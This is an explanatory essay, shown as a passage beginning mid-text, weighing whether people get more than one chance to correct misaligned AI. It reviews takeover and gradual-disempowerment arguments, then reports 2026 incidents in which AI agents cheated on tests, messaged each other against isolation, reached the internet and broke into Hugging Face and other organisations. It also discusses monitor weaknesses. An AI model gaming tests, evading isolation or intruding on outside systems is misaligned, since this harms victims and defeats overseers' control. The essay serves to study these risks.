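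Carlsmith also notes that people can sometimes survive a critical try without skill. Nobody knows whether ordinary training tends to produce AIs that pretend to be aligned in order to gain power later. If it doesn't, an AI could turn out to be safe even though its developers didn't know how to prevent such pretence, but they would still have taken a reckless gamble.

### Learning from failures that people survive

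Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepts that there will be a critical try but expects people to learn much more before it than Yudkowsky does. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that they can study small-scale models of alignment failures and develop better ways to understand what happens inside an AI. He argues that they can also study deception in advance, and that solving it would let them study other problems they might otherwise never see.

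He also doubts that AI will leap suddenly from weak to overwhelmingly powerful. Developers can keep training AIs as they gradually become more intelligent, so safety methods don't have to survive one huge change in conditions. An AI that hid its abilities would also do worse in training, which rewards impressive results. And before any AI could easily defeat humanity, other AIs could probably speed up alignment research.

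This last hope depends on whether people could recognise a good answer. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, MIRI's president, think that humans can't tell which proposed solutions to alignment are right. Christiano replies that in almost every field, checking an idea is much easier than thinking of it. That is often true of proofs and of software that people can run, but less clearly true of a proposal whose failure would appear only once an AI was able to take over.

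*Putting up Bumpers*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, argues that even if researchers can't solve alignment for early human-level systems, they can find ways to catch and fix misaligned models. This would make many potentially fatal errors recoverable, provided that the safeguards work before the AI can defeat them.

Christiano thinks there may be little time between weak AI and very strong AI, and that a takeover could be abrupt. People usually settle technical disputes by seeing what fails, but developers can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so experience may not force them to solve it in time. He is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky about the science, but thinks companies and governments may not use its findings. The history of leaded petrol supports this worry, since doctors warned of the harm decades before most countries acted.

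### Does gradual progress give more than one chance?

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Clara Collier objected in her review, *More Was Possible*, that their claim of a single chance depends on a sudden leap in AI. She thinks that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people will have "more than one shot at the goal".

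The novelist and alignment researcher Max Harms replied that gradual progress lets people practice on easier goals but doesn't give them a second chance at the hard one. If a weak AI tries to take over and fails, people may learn something useful, but they still have no experience with an AI that could succeed. He compared this to deflecting a newly discovered asteroid. Earlier space missions would help a great deal, but people would still have only one attempt.

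The comparison with an asteroid depends on when people discover it. If each attempt takes four years, including the time to see whether it worked, ten years' warning would allow two attempts and five years' warning only one. A failed attempt would use up time but would not make the asteroid arrive sooner. A failure with a sufficiently powerful AI, however early it happened, would leave no time for another attempt.

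In her answer to Harms, Collier questioned whether every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. She expects a wide range of ability levels at which AIs outperform human experts but still cannot defeat everyone, partly because tasks such as making a new biological weapon may need many slow experiments. The outcome in that range would depend on how people and other AIs respond. She would have agreed with a book that called the risk unacceptably high, but she objected that Yudkowsky and Soares claimed certainty.

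Harms is right that a rehearsal is not a second attempt. But Collier's point matters more for estimating the risk, because a long series of rehearsals that closely resemble the real attempt would make a single attempt much safer, as it did for Apollo.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) go further in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They see no reason to expect a sharp line between AIs too weak to resist control and AIs able to kill everyone. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to simply shut down, but it cannot conquer the world. They think AIs will pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can observe problems and fix them. All three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, so they have a commercial interest in the question, but their arguments still deserve an answer on their merits.

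They also compare AI to genetically engineering people to be more intelligent. After many generations, the enhanced people might be able to defeat everyone else, but earlier generations would have given plenty of warning. The analogy is reasonable for gradual change, but an important weakness is that children take about twenty years to grow up, while companies often release new AI models within months of each other.

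Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which gave humans a taste for ice cream that nobody could have predicted. Barnett and colleagues also object that this is weak evidence, since training adjusts an AI's internal connections directly, whereas evolution can shape a brain only through genes. They say the theory makes no testable predictions about today's systems, and that successive versions of OpenAI's GPT models became much easier to control because the company found and patched problems. They add that a colleague's home-made cookies could be poisoned, but nobody should believe they are without specific evidence.

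The improvement in those models is good evidence that people can correct AIs that are unable to stop them. It is weaker evidence about AIs that could stop them, because none of the models was capable of taking over the world. The cookie example also relies on long experience of colleagues, most of whom do not poison each other, and nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent AIs. Barnett and colleagues argue that when AIs have behaved badly, their apparent motives have been recognisably human rather than alien. That is not very reassuring, since a human far more capable than everyone else could also be extremely dangerous. They wrote before AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers in 2026, though people survived those failures and could learn from them.

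Critics are right that Yudkowsky and Soares have not shown that disaster is nearly certain. Kraus likewise considers it unproven that there is a clean break between AIs that people can safely study and AIs past the point of no return. But nobody has shown that the last step to superintelligence will be safe either. Before the Trinity test, physicists could assess whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere by comparing how fast burning air would gain and lose energy. AI researchers have no similar way to calculate whether a superintelligence will try to take over.

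### An AI's first attempt

An AI that tried to seize power would also face a critical try. It could not rehearse the whole attempt in the real world, and it might misjudge people's defences or its own abilities. If it failed, people could shut it down and look for similar faults in other AIs.

This is a good reason to doubt stories in which every step of a takeover goes perfectly. It may also push a misaligned AI into acting too early. If the AI expected its developers to replace it within months, it might prefer a small chance of success to none. Its early attempt would warn people while they could still respond.

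Defeating one AI's takeover attempt would not prevent another AI from trying, and a single successful takeover could leave people with no chance to try again. If each of five attempts had a 10% chance of success, people would have a 59% chance of defeating them all. Their odds would improve if they learned from every attempt, but later AIs might learn from the same records.

### How much carries over?

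Most of these writers think people will learn something from weaker AIs, but they disagree about how much of it will still apply to an AI that could take over.

Suppose that safety methods that work on one generation of AI have a 95% chance of working on the next. If people test and repair the methods at every generation, the methods face only one untested step when they reach the first generation that could take over, and they have a 95% chance of working on it. If ability instead jumps by the equivalent of ten generations at once, that chance falls to 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%. Gradual progress therefore helps a lot in this example, even though the methods must still work the first time on a dangerous generation. Some risk remains and builds up over time, since the chance of getting through that generation and the next five is only about 74%.

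The figure of 95% is invented, and Yudkowsky would reject the assumption that it stays the same at every step. He expects the decisive generation to be much more dangerous than the ones before it, because a misaligned AI that can win no longer has a reason to behave well. Christiano expects researchers to find and study this kind of deception earlier. Some evidence could help to decide between them:

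- Researchers could publish predictions of how the next generation will behave, using only what they know about the current one, and count how often they are wrong. Frequent surprises would suggest that little carries over.
- One team could secretly train an AI to have a hidden goal and ask another team to find it. If the second team usually succeeded, even with more capable AIs, people would have less need to rely on how an AI behaves.
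- Researchers could give an AI what looks like a real chance to escape, inside a sealed system, and compare its behaviour with what it does when it knows that people are watching.
- They could measure how many physical experiments an AI needs to develop a new technology. If it still needed many slow ones, a takeover that depended on new technology would take longer, and people would have more time to stop it.

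Bad results would be easier to interpret than good ones. If an AI tried to escape from the sealed system, researchers would know that their methods had failed. If it did not try, it might be safe, or it might have realised it was being tested. To tell the difference, researchers would need to understand its reasoning well enough to know whether it believed the chance to escape was real.

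## Could AI wear away the ability to correct mistakes gradually?

A misaligned AI that seized power would suddenly end people's ability to correct mistakes. People could also lose that ability over decades, even if every AI did roughly what its users asked. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the future in this way.

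According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence over important decisions and have no realistic way to regain it. Relying on AI isn't enough to cause this. A patient lets a surgeon decide how to operate, for example, but can choose a different surgeon next time. Four changes could make influence harder to regain: people might forget how to do the work, institutions might be unable to manage without AI, models might spread beyond anyone's control, and those who profit from AI might block reform.

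### Losing the skill

Some of the best evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could become cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the live video, and researchers can count how many growths doctors find after they stop using it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Polish study of 19 doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies, all done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of growth, in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

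A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and found no clear loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
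|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final results were about the same as at the start. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so the trial is evidence against a very large loss but does not rule out a moderate one. Neither study followed doctors who had relied on AI for many years or had never worked without it.

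People who start with AI may never gain the skill at all. In an experiment at Anthropic, published in 2026 by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 52 mostly junior software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. In a quiz soon afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. One short task can't show whether the gap lasts. But if AI slowed learning this way throughout a profession, the profession would have fewer experts to replace those who retired. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms and students also have less reason to pay for training in work they expect AI to take over.

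A profession can correct the loss of a skill while some of its members still have that skill. In 2013, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because it worried that constant use of the autopilot was weakening their skills.

### Reviewers who cannot review

Skill matters for correction because somebody has to catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI handles 10,000 cases and gets 2% of them wrong. If human reviewers catch 80% of the errors, 40 get through. If the AI improves until it gets only 1% wrong, but the reviewers have become careless and catch only 20% of the errors, 80 get through, which is twice as many as before even though the AI makes half as many.

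Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that the most serious failure of AI safety may be a whole society gradually losing its ability to correct mistakes. They describe "fictional human oversight", in which a person formally approves an AI's decisions but lacks the time, evidence, expertise or authority to reject them. They also worry that AI-written material will fill the sources that people and later AIs learn from. AIs trained repeatedly on such material, without enough fresh human data, can stop learning about rare cases, which people often need to recognise unusual errors.

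Kasneci and Kasneci call their paper a perspective piece and do not measure how common any of this is. Its graphs of growing over-reliance and accumulating risk illustrate hypotheses, not data. The paper suggests ways to test the argument, such as planting known errors to see how many reviewers catch, or timing how long an organisation takes to detect a mistake and recover. A high approval rate would prove little, since it could mean either that the AI is nearly always right or that reviewers have stopped checking.

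Sánchez describes experiments in which wrong AI suggestions made people reading mammograms much less accurate and misled even doctors trained to use AI critically. This is evidence that AI can mislead reviewers while they are using it, but not that society's ability to correct errors is declining.

### Too dependent to switch off

The British Post Office's experience with Horizon, an accounting system that did not use AI, shows how hard it can be to give up faulty software. The Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches in 1999. Bugs made it look as if money was missing, but the Post Office insisted that the software was reliable, and courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches. In 2019 a judge ruled that Horizon had contained serious bugs, and in 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions. The Post Office was still using a later version in 2025,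 because its counters could not operate without it and its attempt to build a replacement had failed.

Institutions often become dependent on AI for good reasons. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women in which AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. But a hospital that cut its staff in proportion would lose the spare resources that make correction possible. If it had to switch the AI off, it could read only about 56% of its scans, and training new radiologists takes years.

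*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how the same thing could happen to a government. Officials treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and bypass it. This leaves fewer people able to judge the next decision, which makes bypassing them again seem more sensible. Citizens might still have their votes, but nobody would have the expertise to challenge the AI's recommendations. The cycle is plausible, but officials could stop it at any stage by continuing to pay for people who can do the work.

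### Models that nobody can recall

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not delete those that people had already saved.

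A company that keeps an AI model on its own computers can repair or withdraw it for everyone overnight. Once it has released the weights, it can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it. Asking people to delete their copies of the old one would work only if everyone complied. If 10,000 people had a copy and each independently had a 99.9% chance of deleting it, the chance that all of them did would be about 1 in 22,000. Users can also remove a released model's safeguards. In 2023 researchers reported that they had undone most of the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

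Releasing weights is therefore irrevocable, but the harm depends on what the model can do. LLaMA was too weak to cause a global disaster, and better models soon replaced it. Releasing weights can also help people correct mistakes, because independent researchers can examine the model and users don't depend on one company to keep it running. Even with these benefits, it would be much harder to justify releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Its developer would have to assess the danger before release, because the copies couldn't be recalled if the danger were discovered later.

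### Those who benefit can block change

By 1950 researchers had good evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. Tobacco companies spent decades funding research that cast doubt on this evidence, advertising cigarettes and lobbying politicians, and the US Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate cigarettes until 2009. Kulveit and colleagues use the industry as an example of how economic power can influence law and culture. Such opposition is one reason technologies become harder to control as they spread, a pattern Collingridge described.

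Americans eventually corrected much of the mistake. The share of adults who smoked fell from about 42% in 1965 to less than 12% in 2022. Doctors, smokers and state governments could fight the tobacco companies in elections, in court and in the press. AI companies also have reasons to resist regulation, and for now their opponents can fight back in the same ways. Kulveit and colleagues ask what would happen to those means of fighting back if governments and firms no longer needed most people.

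### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well, though far from perfectly. They do so partly because people make them, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Even a dictator needs human police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

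AI could weaken that need even if no AI seeks power. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do others. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to decide what to calculate. AI may eventually make that decision too. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision might then lose to a faster competitor, and a government might fear falling behind its rivals in the same way.

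The early signs could be reassuring. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first, while people are still needed for the remaining tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. People might wait for clear evidence of harm and get it only after they had lost most of their bargaining power.

States that rely on oil revenue offer a partial precedent, because their governments depend less on taxing citizens. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent a great deal of oil money on their citizens, who can live fairly well but cannot vote out their rulers. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, cites these two countries and Venezuela and claims that most people in such countries live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one as it grew rich, so the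 institutions a country has before AI replaces its workers may matter a lot.

A government could keep people fed by taxing AI and sharing the money. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. *Position* recommends passing such taxes before governments lose the incentive to help, but a later government could repeal them.

People might live comfortably under what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which they grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Either could be an existential catastrophe if permanent, because people could no longer direct their civilisation. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing disempowerment.

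### Would everyone lose power?

In rough notes called *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that people could lose their wages without losing their wealth. They would still own the companies and computers, so the income from AI's work would go to them, and competition gives a firm no reason to let its AIs keep the money. Most of this wealth might belong to very few people, but Davidson doubts that those few would lose control too, unless their AIs were misaligned. Only a few governments and companies would have to cooperate, and truthful AI advisers could warn them where competition was leading. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

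Davidson also thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people, since human leaders are often selfish or incompetent. And because the problem would develop gradually, people could study it as it appeared and use AI to help solve it.

Defenders of the argument reply that ownership is only as secure as the government that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments cannot. People can also keep formal authority after losing real power. British people still pay taxes to His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the king no longer decides what they pay. This example supports the defenders less than it seems to, because English kings lost their power visibly, through a civil war, an execution and a revolution.

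Davidson is probably right that a small group of people keeping control is more likely than no one keeping it. But if a few owners and officials controlled the AIs and did not want to correct a mistake, most people would be no more able to correct it than if the AIs were in charge. He hopes people could respond in time, but this assumes they would still have the skills, money and votes to do so.

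In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a different objection, that such scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. Jedlička argues that people who expected to lose their work and influence would organise, and that the expectation alone might cause upheaval before the AI arrived. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, similarly predicts that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

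The history of tobacco suggests that opposition does arise but can take decades to succeed. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI-run surveillance and policing would let governments stop protests before they grew. Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt that a decline would be smooth and unopposed, but people could still lose the conflict.

### Making a mistake permanent

Rulers who ignore their people have rarely been able to control the future for long. They die, and their successors want different things. If each new ruler had a 90% chance of keeping the founder's aims, those aims would have a 35% chance of surviving ten successions.

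AI could remove this limit and make lock-in possible, meaning that a regime or set of values becomes extremely hard to change. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values for millions of years and plausibly trillions.

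Preserving the values means copying data. Suppose an institution stores them in a file of a billion bits, keeps seven copies, and once a year corrects any bit that disagrees with the majority. Suppose also that each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of changing in a year. An error lasts only if at least four copies go wrong at the same place in the same year, and the chance of that happening anywhere in the file is about 3.5% over a trillion years. The copies must fail independently, like Eubanks's hard drives. Such redundancy would help people recover lost knowledge, but here it would also preserve the founders' mistakes.

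Applying the values is harder because new situations arise that the founders never considered. But AIs do not age, so the institution could keep an unaltered copy of an early AI and ask it how to interpret the founders' wishes. The institution would also need protection from rivals and rebels. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be protected if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

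Some of the steps towards disempowerment and lock-in are claims about technology, and others are claims about what people and institutions would do.

| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| AI can do nearly all the work that people do | Technical |
| Firms and governments replace people with it | Political and economic |
| They stop serving people they no longer need | Political |
| Data can last for millions of years without errors | Technical |
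| AIs keep to the stored goals in new situations | Technical |
| No rival or rebellion can defeat the institution | Both |
| Its founders leave no way to change its goals | Political |

The claim about data is the best supported, since engineers already use error correction. Nobody has shown that AIs would keep to complicated goals for even a century. Deliberate lock-in would require people to solve much of the alignment problem first, so progress on alignment could increase the danger. Before *AGI and lock-in* appeared, Holden Karnofsky acknowledged in *Weak point in “most important century”* that lock-in was a weak point in his argument that this could be the most important century in history, and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues made the case in much more detail, but arguing that lock-in is feasible doesn't show that anyone will do it.

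### Electricity and computing

People have depended deeply on earlier technologies without losing the ability to correct mistakes made with them. On 14 August 2003 about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity, partly because a software fault had disabled the alarms in an Ohio control room. Most had power again within about two days. Investigators worked out what had happened, and in 2005 Congress passed a law that led to compulsory reliability standards replacing voluntary ones.

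Similarly, many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies depended on these programs and could not simply switch them off, and many of the programmers who understood them had retired. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and brought some of the retired programmers back, and only minor failures occurred in January 2000. Their dependence on the programs made the repairs expensive, but it also gave them a strong reason to pay.

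AI may turn out to be like electricity and ordinary computers, and it could make correction easier by finding faults that people miss. But those earlier technologies left people to notice problems and decide what to do about them. They also made most workers more productive, so firms and governments still needed those workers. AI could take over the noticing and deciding as well. Its failures may also be less obvious than a power cut, because a wrong recommendation may look just like a right one. If AIs wrote the safety reports, the news about them and the advice to ministers, people would need experts or other AIs without the same faults to discover a problem.

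## How well have AI mistakes been caught and corrected so far?

The victims of a serious AI failure in July 2026 were the first to discover it. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks using tools such as a web browser.) Hugging Face had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but it didn't know whose AI was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

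### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran them as tens of thousands of separate agents in a closed environment, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Most of the messages were about how to cheat on the test. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how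 the scoring worked. They joined even though their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

OpenAI's staff had several earlier chances to stop this, according to OpenAI's own technical report on the incident, published in August.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents were leaving messages for one another and had reached the internet without permission | Agents kept doing both in June |
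| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents in a cybersecurity test | The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal server | Staff shut the server down and fixed the flaw, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert pointed to the same kind of test | Staff found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, stopped the tests and told the company |

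The attack itself lasted from 11 to 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, according to Dubach's summary of its timeline. It was already fading by then. Many agents had reached the end of their runs by the morning of 12 July, including all those that Wijk and colleagues had identified as coordinating the attack.

OpenAI's staff saw the first signs 46 days before the attack but linked their agents to it only a week after it ended. Nobody with the authority to stop the tests understood what the signs meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed these warnings or failed to act on them, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

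The restart on 7 July was probably the worst error. Staff had fixed the flaw they knew about, but agents found another and were back on the internet the next day. Something similar happened to the US Air Force in 1980, when it had removed the cause of one false alarm and a faulty chip then caused more. In OpenAI's case, though, repairing a server could not remove what the main model in the attack had learned in training, while agents were able to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI also found that cheating had increased during the training that led up to the incident. In one task, an agent was rewarded for copying a hidden answer, which made the model more likely to cheat again.

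During the attack, the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's live systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face could replace the credentials but could not make the code secret again. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

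### Cases that came to light later

After the attack, AI companies searched their records and found more cases of similar behaviour. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The table lists some of the cases that companies and researchers have made public.

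| Case | When it happened | When it came to light | Response | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests | From April | 30 July | Anthropic suspended some tests and training | A harmful program ran on 15 systems |
| An OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September, when the government learned of it | The government began a forensic investigation | The agent read non-public files |
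| AI agents tried to break into a Canadian government archive | 28 May and 9 June | 28 September | Canadian officials began a review | No sign that the attempts succeeded |
| An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | 18 July | 9 October | Anthropic began changing its training | None, as the tip went to spam |

The figure of 15 systems comes from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) adds that in Australia an agent also wrote files to an internal government server. The Canadian and Philadelphia cases are from Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Transluce, the research group that reported the Canadian attempts, thought they resembled the behaviour of OpenAI's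 agents but could not confidently attribute them. In September Google also confirmed an incident that occurred in May during a test of its Gemini model.

The Australian government learned about the Medicare case 84 days after it happened, and the Philadelphia case took 83 days to become public. None of the four cases seems to have done much lasting harm, but that was partly luck. An organisation that doesn't know about an intrusion cannot check what the intruder changed, so a more serious intrusion could have kept doing damage throughout the delay.

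California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the claims. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

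### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying things and receiving rewards, stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. In an August post, OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests of its models and suspended its riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

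On 20 September, a configuration error gave an OpenAI research model limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and fixed the flaws they found. On 28 September, it also delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour.

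These decisions are good evidence that AI companies can change course after a failure, even at considerable expense. The delayed release is especially encouraging because OpenAI acted before customers had the model. It is much harder to tell whether the repairs work. OpenAI said its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this does not rule out a more difficult route. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had since patched those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

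The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to study the root causes of such incidents and check whether a company's planned repairs would address them. The August investigation could not do this because OpenAI's planned repairs were outside its scope. In November OpenAI began a pilot programme that gives METR and three other groups access to its internal systems. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that one of the groups, Apollo Research, may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can still withhold material. Boiler inspectors under the American law of 1838 had a similar problem, because they depended on the owners they were supposed to check.

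### Weak learning or better detection?

By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. A number like that is hard to interpret, because

incidents found = incidents that happen × share that people find

The number of known incidents can rise even when fewer incidents happen. If 200 happen in one period and people find 10% of them, the count is 20. If 100 happen in the next period and people find half, the count rises to 50. The count also depends on how many AI agents are at work, just as American boiler explosions remained common in the 1880s partly because there were more boilers.

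Incidents are better sorted by when they happened than by when they became public. The Australian, Canadian and Gemini cases all became public in September but happened before the attack on Hugging Face, so they show that people searched harder after the attack, not that the later repairs failed.

Those repairs did not prevent the incident of 20 September. But the dates imply that OpenAI paused training on about the same day, whereas in the summer it took 55 days from the first signs to stop the tests. OpenAI therefore seems to have become better at stopping agents than at preventing them from getting out. One incident is weak evidence for this, especially since nobody can count unnoticed escapes. Companies could provide better evidence by publishing the number of incidents per million agent runs, by date of occurrence, and how long they took to notice each one.

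### Is correction keeping up?

OpenAI now plans to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting dangerous behaviour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. In July, agents first regained internet access just after midnight (UTC) on the 8th and began extracting secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 on the 11th, more than 76 hours later. A one-hour response would have been fast enough if the monitors had detected the first escape. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but it is easier to design monitoring for a known incident than to detect something new.

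Changing how companies train and test AI takes much longer than stopping a test, and models improve in the meantime. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete in 50% of attempts, measured by how long it would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates from the UK government's AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months.

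At the four-month rate, the length of tasks that models can do would grow by about 60% in the 84 days that Australia's government took to learn of the Medicare case. At METR's rate, it would almost double. However, METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and one model had reached at least 16 hours by spring 2026. A model that can do longer tasks is not necessarily more dangerous, and the trend could slow.

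Laws change more slowly still. The European Union postponed its main duties for high-risk AI from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year to August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). At the four-month doubling rate, the tasks models can handle could become 16 times as long during the longer delay, which is 16 months. The comparison is a little unfair to the EU, because the postponed duties cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring and would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. A law also doesn't have to change with every new model. A duty to report incidents within a week, for example, would be as useful for a model released in 2028 as for one released today.

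The slowest part may be finding out why a model misbehaved. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. If it took four months and a company replaced its best model every two months, the findings would always describe a model the company had already replaced. They could still be useful if the new model had the same fault, but somebody would have to check whether it did.

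### Using AI to correct AI

AI itself might speed up this work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could develop training methods to reduce ten known faults in other models, including deception, seeking power, cheating on tasks and agreeing with users who are wrong.

For each fault, five agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then used the method to train a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program tested the model and calculated how much of the possible improvement it had achieved:

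share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

where 1 is a perfect score. If a model improved from 0.6 to 0.8, the method had closed half the gap. Each fault had three to five such tests, and the researchers combined the results by taking their geometric mean. If a method closed 80% of the gap on one test and none on another, an ordinary average would give it 40%, but the geometric mean gives it zero. The agents therefore had to improve on every test. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

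For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still helped on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced the faults in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

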